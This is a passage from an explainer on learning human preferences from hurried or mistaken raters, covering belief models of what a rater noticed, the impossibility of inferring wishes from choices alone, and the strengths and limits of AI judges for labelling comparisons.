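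Li and colleagues warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing because people's attention varies, and suggest using eye-tracking to filter out bad data. For preference comparisons, recording whether the rater reached the sentence with the dose would probably be more useful than recording the total time.

### Modelling what the rater believed

If a developer knows what a rater failed to notice, it can sometimes work out what she would have preferred if she had noticed it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe outputs by their features and distinguish the features an output has from those the rater believes it has:

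her score = believed features × her weights

true value to her = actual features × her weights

Suppose only two features matter to her, a wrong dose and a thorough explanation. She judges the two painkiller answers and a third, C, which is brief and recommends a dose that anyone would see is absurd.

| Answer | What she believes | What is true | Her score | True value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
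| A | Right dose, brief | Right dose, brief | 0 | 0 |
| B | Right dose, thorough | Wrong dose, thorough | 1 | −4 |
| C | Wrong dose, brief | Wrong dose, brief | −5 | −5 |

Her score for B shows that thoroughness is worth 1 to her, and her score for C shows that a wrong dose is worth −5. The algorithm can therefore calculate that B is worth −4 to her and rank A above it, even though she scored B higher. Lowering β could not reverse her judgement.

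Without C, her scores would fit any weight on a wrong dose, including a positive one. Lang and Forré give a similar example in which an evaluator overlooks a security flaw in some code. If she never notices a flaw in the code she judges, her feedback fits a reward function that gives flaws a positive weight. Adding one piece of code in which she does notice a flaw solves the problem.

They prove that the true values can be recovered whenever the actual features of every possible output are a weighted sum of the features the rater believed she saw in the outputs she judged. Here, B's actual features are the sum of what she saw in B (a thorough explanation) and what she saw in C (a wrong dose). Prior knowledge about her weights can sometimes make up for missing examples.

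A belief model requires the developer to know which features matter, which ones each output has and which ones the rater thought it had. The main analysis also assumes that the rater can give an exact score, but a comparison shows only which answer she prefers. If the developer knows that B's dose is wrong and cares only about accuracy, it can correct the label. A belief model is more useful when the developer knows the facts but needs people to say how much they matter, for example how much thoroughness would make up for a minor error.

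Lang and Forré show that the belief model doesn't have to be exact. A broader model also works if it can represent everything the true model can and still leaves only one answer. But a broader model can leave more possibilities open, so it may need more varied examples. Lang and Forré propose building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but nobody has yet shown that a belief model built this way captures what a hurried rater overlooks.

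### Why choices alone are not enough

Each of these corrections assumes something about how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. They call whatever turns a person's wishes into actions a planner. Any set of wishes fits any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. Even if we could predict everything a rater would ever choose, her behaviour would fit all of these explanations:

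- She wants exactly what she chooses, and always chooses perfectly.
- She wants the opposite, and always makes the worst choice.
- She wants nothing, and follows a fixed rule.

The Bradley-Terry formula has the same ambiguity. If we reverse the sign of β and of every reward, each predicted choice stays the same:

(−β) × (−r(A) + r(B)) = β × (r(A) − r(B))

Developers rule out the reversed version by assuming that β is positive. That is very reasonable, but they didn't learn it from the choices.

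Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter either, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A reward function and its opposite need programs of about the same length, and the three crude explanations above are among the shortest. They argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of human biases needs a great deal of detail. The whole result depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely.

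People infer one another's wishes from flawed behaviour every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can do this because they share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. So the theorem doesn't rule out correcting for shortcuts, but a developer has to choose the assumptions it uses, and it can't test all of them by collecting more of the same kind of choices from raters.

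A rater who keeps choosing the longer answer may like length, or she may be using it to avoid checking the answers. Other kinds of data can help to distinguish the two.

| Extra data | What it could show | What the developer still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| A second choice after she learns the right dose | Whether she would give up the longer answer | Her informed choice is closer to what she wants |
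| Pairs with the same content at different lengths | Whether she likes length for its own sake | She noticed that the content was the same |
| A record of the sources she opened | Whether she tried to check | She read what she opened |
| Her own account of what she values | Whether accuracy matters to her | She is sincere and knows her own mind |

The second choice looks most useful, because few people would dispute the assumption behind it and a developer could collect it for only a sample of comparisons. If 45 of the 60 raters who chose B switch to A when they learn the right dose, the developer can treat another uninformed choice of B on a similar pair as 75% likely to be a mistake. That would justify counting the label mostly in favour of A. Lowering β can't make a choice of B count in favour of A.

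### Would AI judges solve the problem?

An AI judge doesn't get bored or lose money by spending longer on a comparison. Horter and colleagues point out that language models don't face the limits on time and resources that encourage people to take shortcuts. A developer can also have an AI judge compare every pair in both orders, which would double the work for human raters. Language models also did well in the graph task, where the goal was to help a learner.

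But language models learn from text written by people, and often from human preferences too. Horter and colleagues cite studies in which models picked up human cognitive biases during initial training or fine-tuning, including one that found amplified biases in moral decisions. A judge model trained on the choices of hurried raters may favour long answers even though it has time to check them.

This can go wrong, as it did with their own judge. For their larger dataset, they asked a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which of two answers was more biased, presenting each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position. On some types of bias, it systematically picked the wrong answer, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type to find where this happened and reverse the verdicts. The corrected verdicts were right 82.2% of the time. ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which they used for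 the smaller dataset, was right 98.0% of the time and needed no such correction. Better judges may therefore need less help, but the developer can find out only by testing them on examples with known answers.

A single AI judge's mistakes are also harder to average out, because the same bias can affect every comparison it labels. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and models trained on similar data may make the same ones.

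Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's explicit choices risks paternalism, but they defend doing so for biases that psychologists have studied for decades. The defence is strongest for questions with a right answer, such as a drug dose, and weakest for matters of taste or politics, where the model may misclassify a person's values as biases.

AI judges are probably most useful for checking facts that raters don't have time to look up, especially when the judges can search for sources. They are less useful for correcting a bias they share with the raters. If both favour long answers, the judge won't flag the choice of B, and β will stay close to 1.
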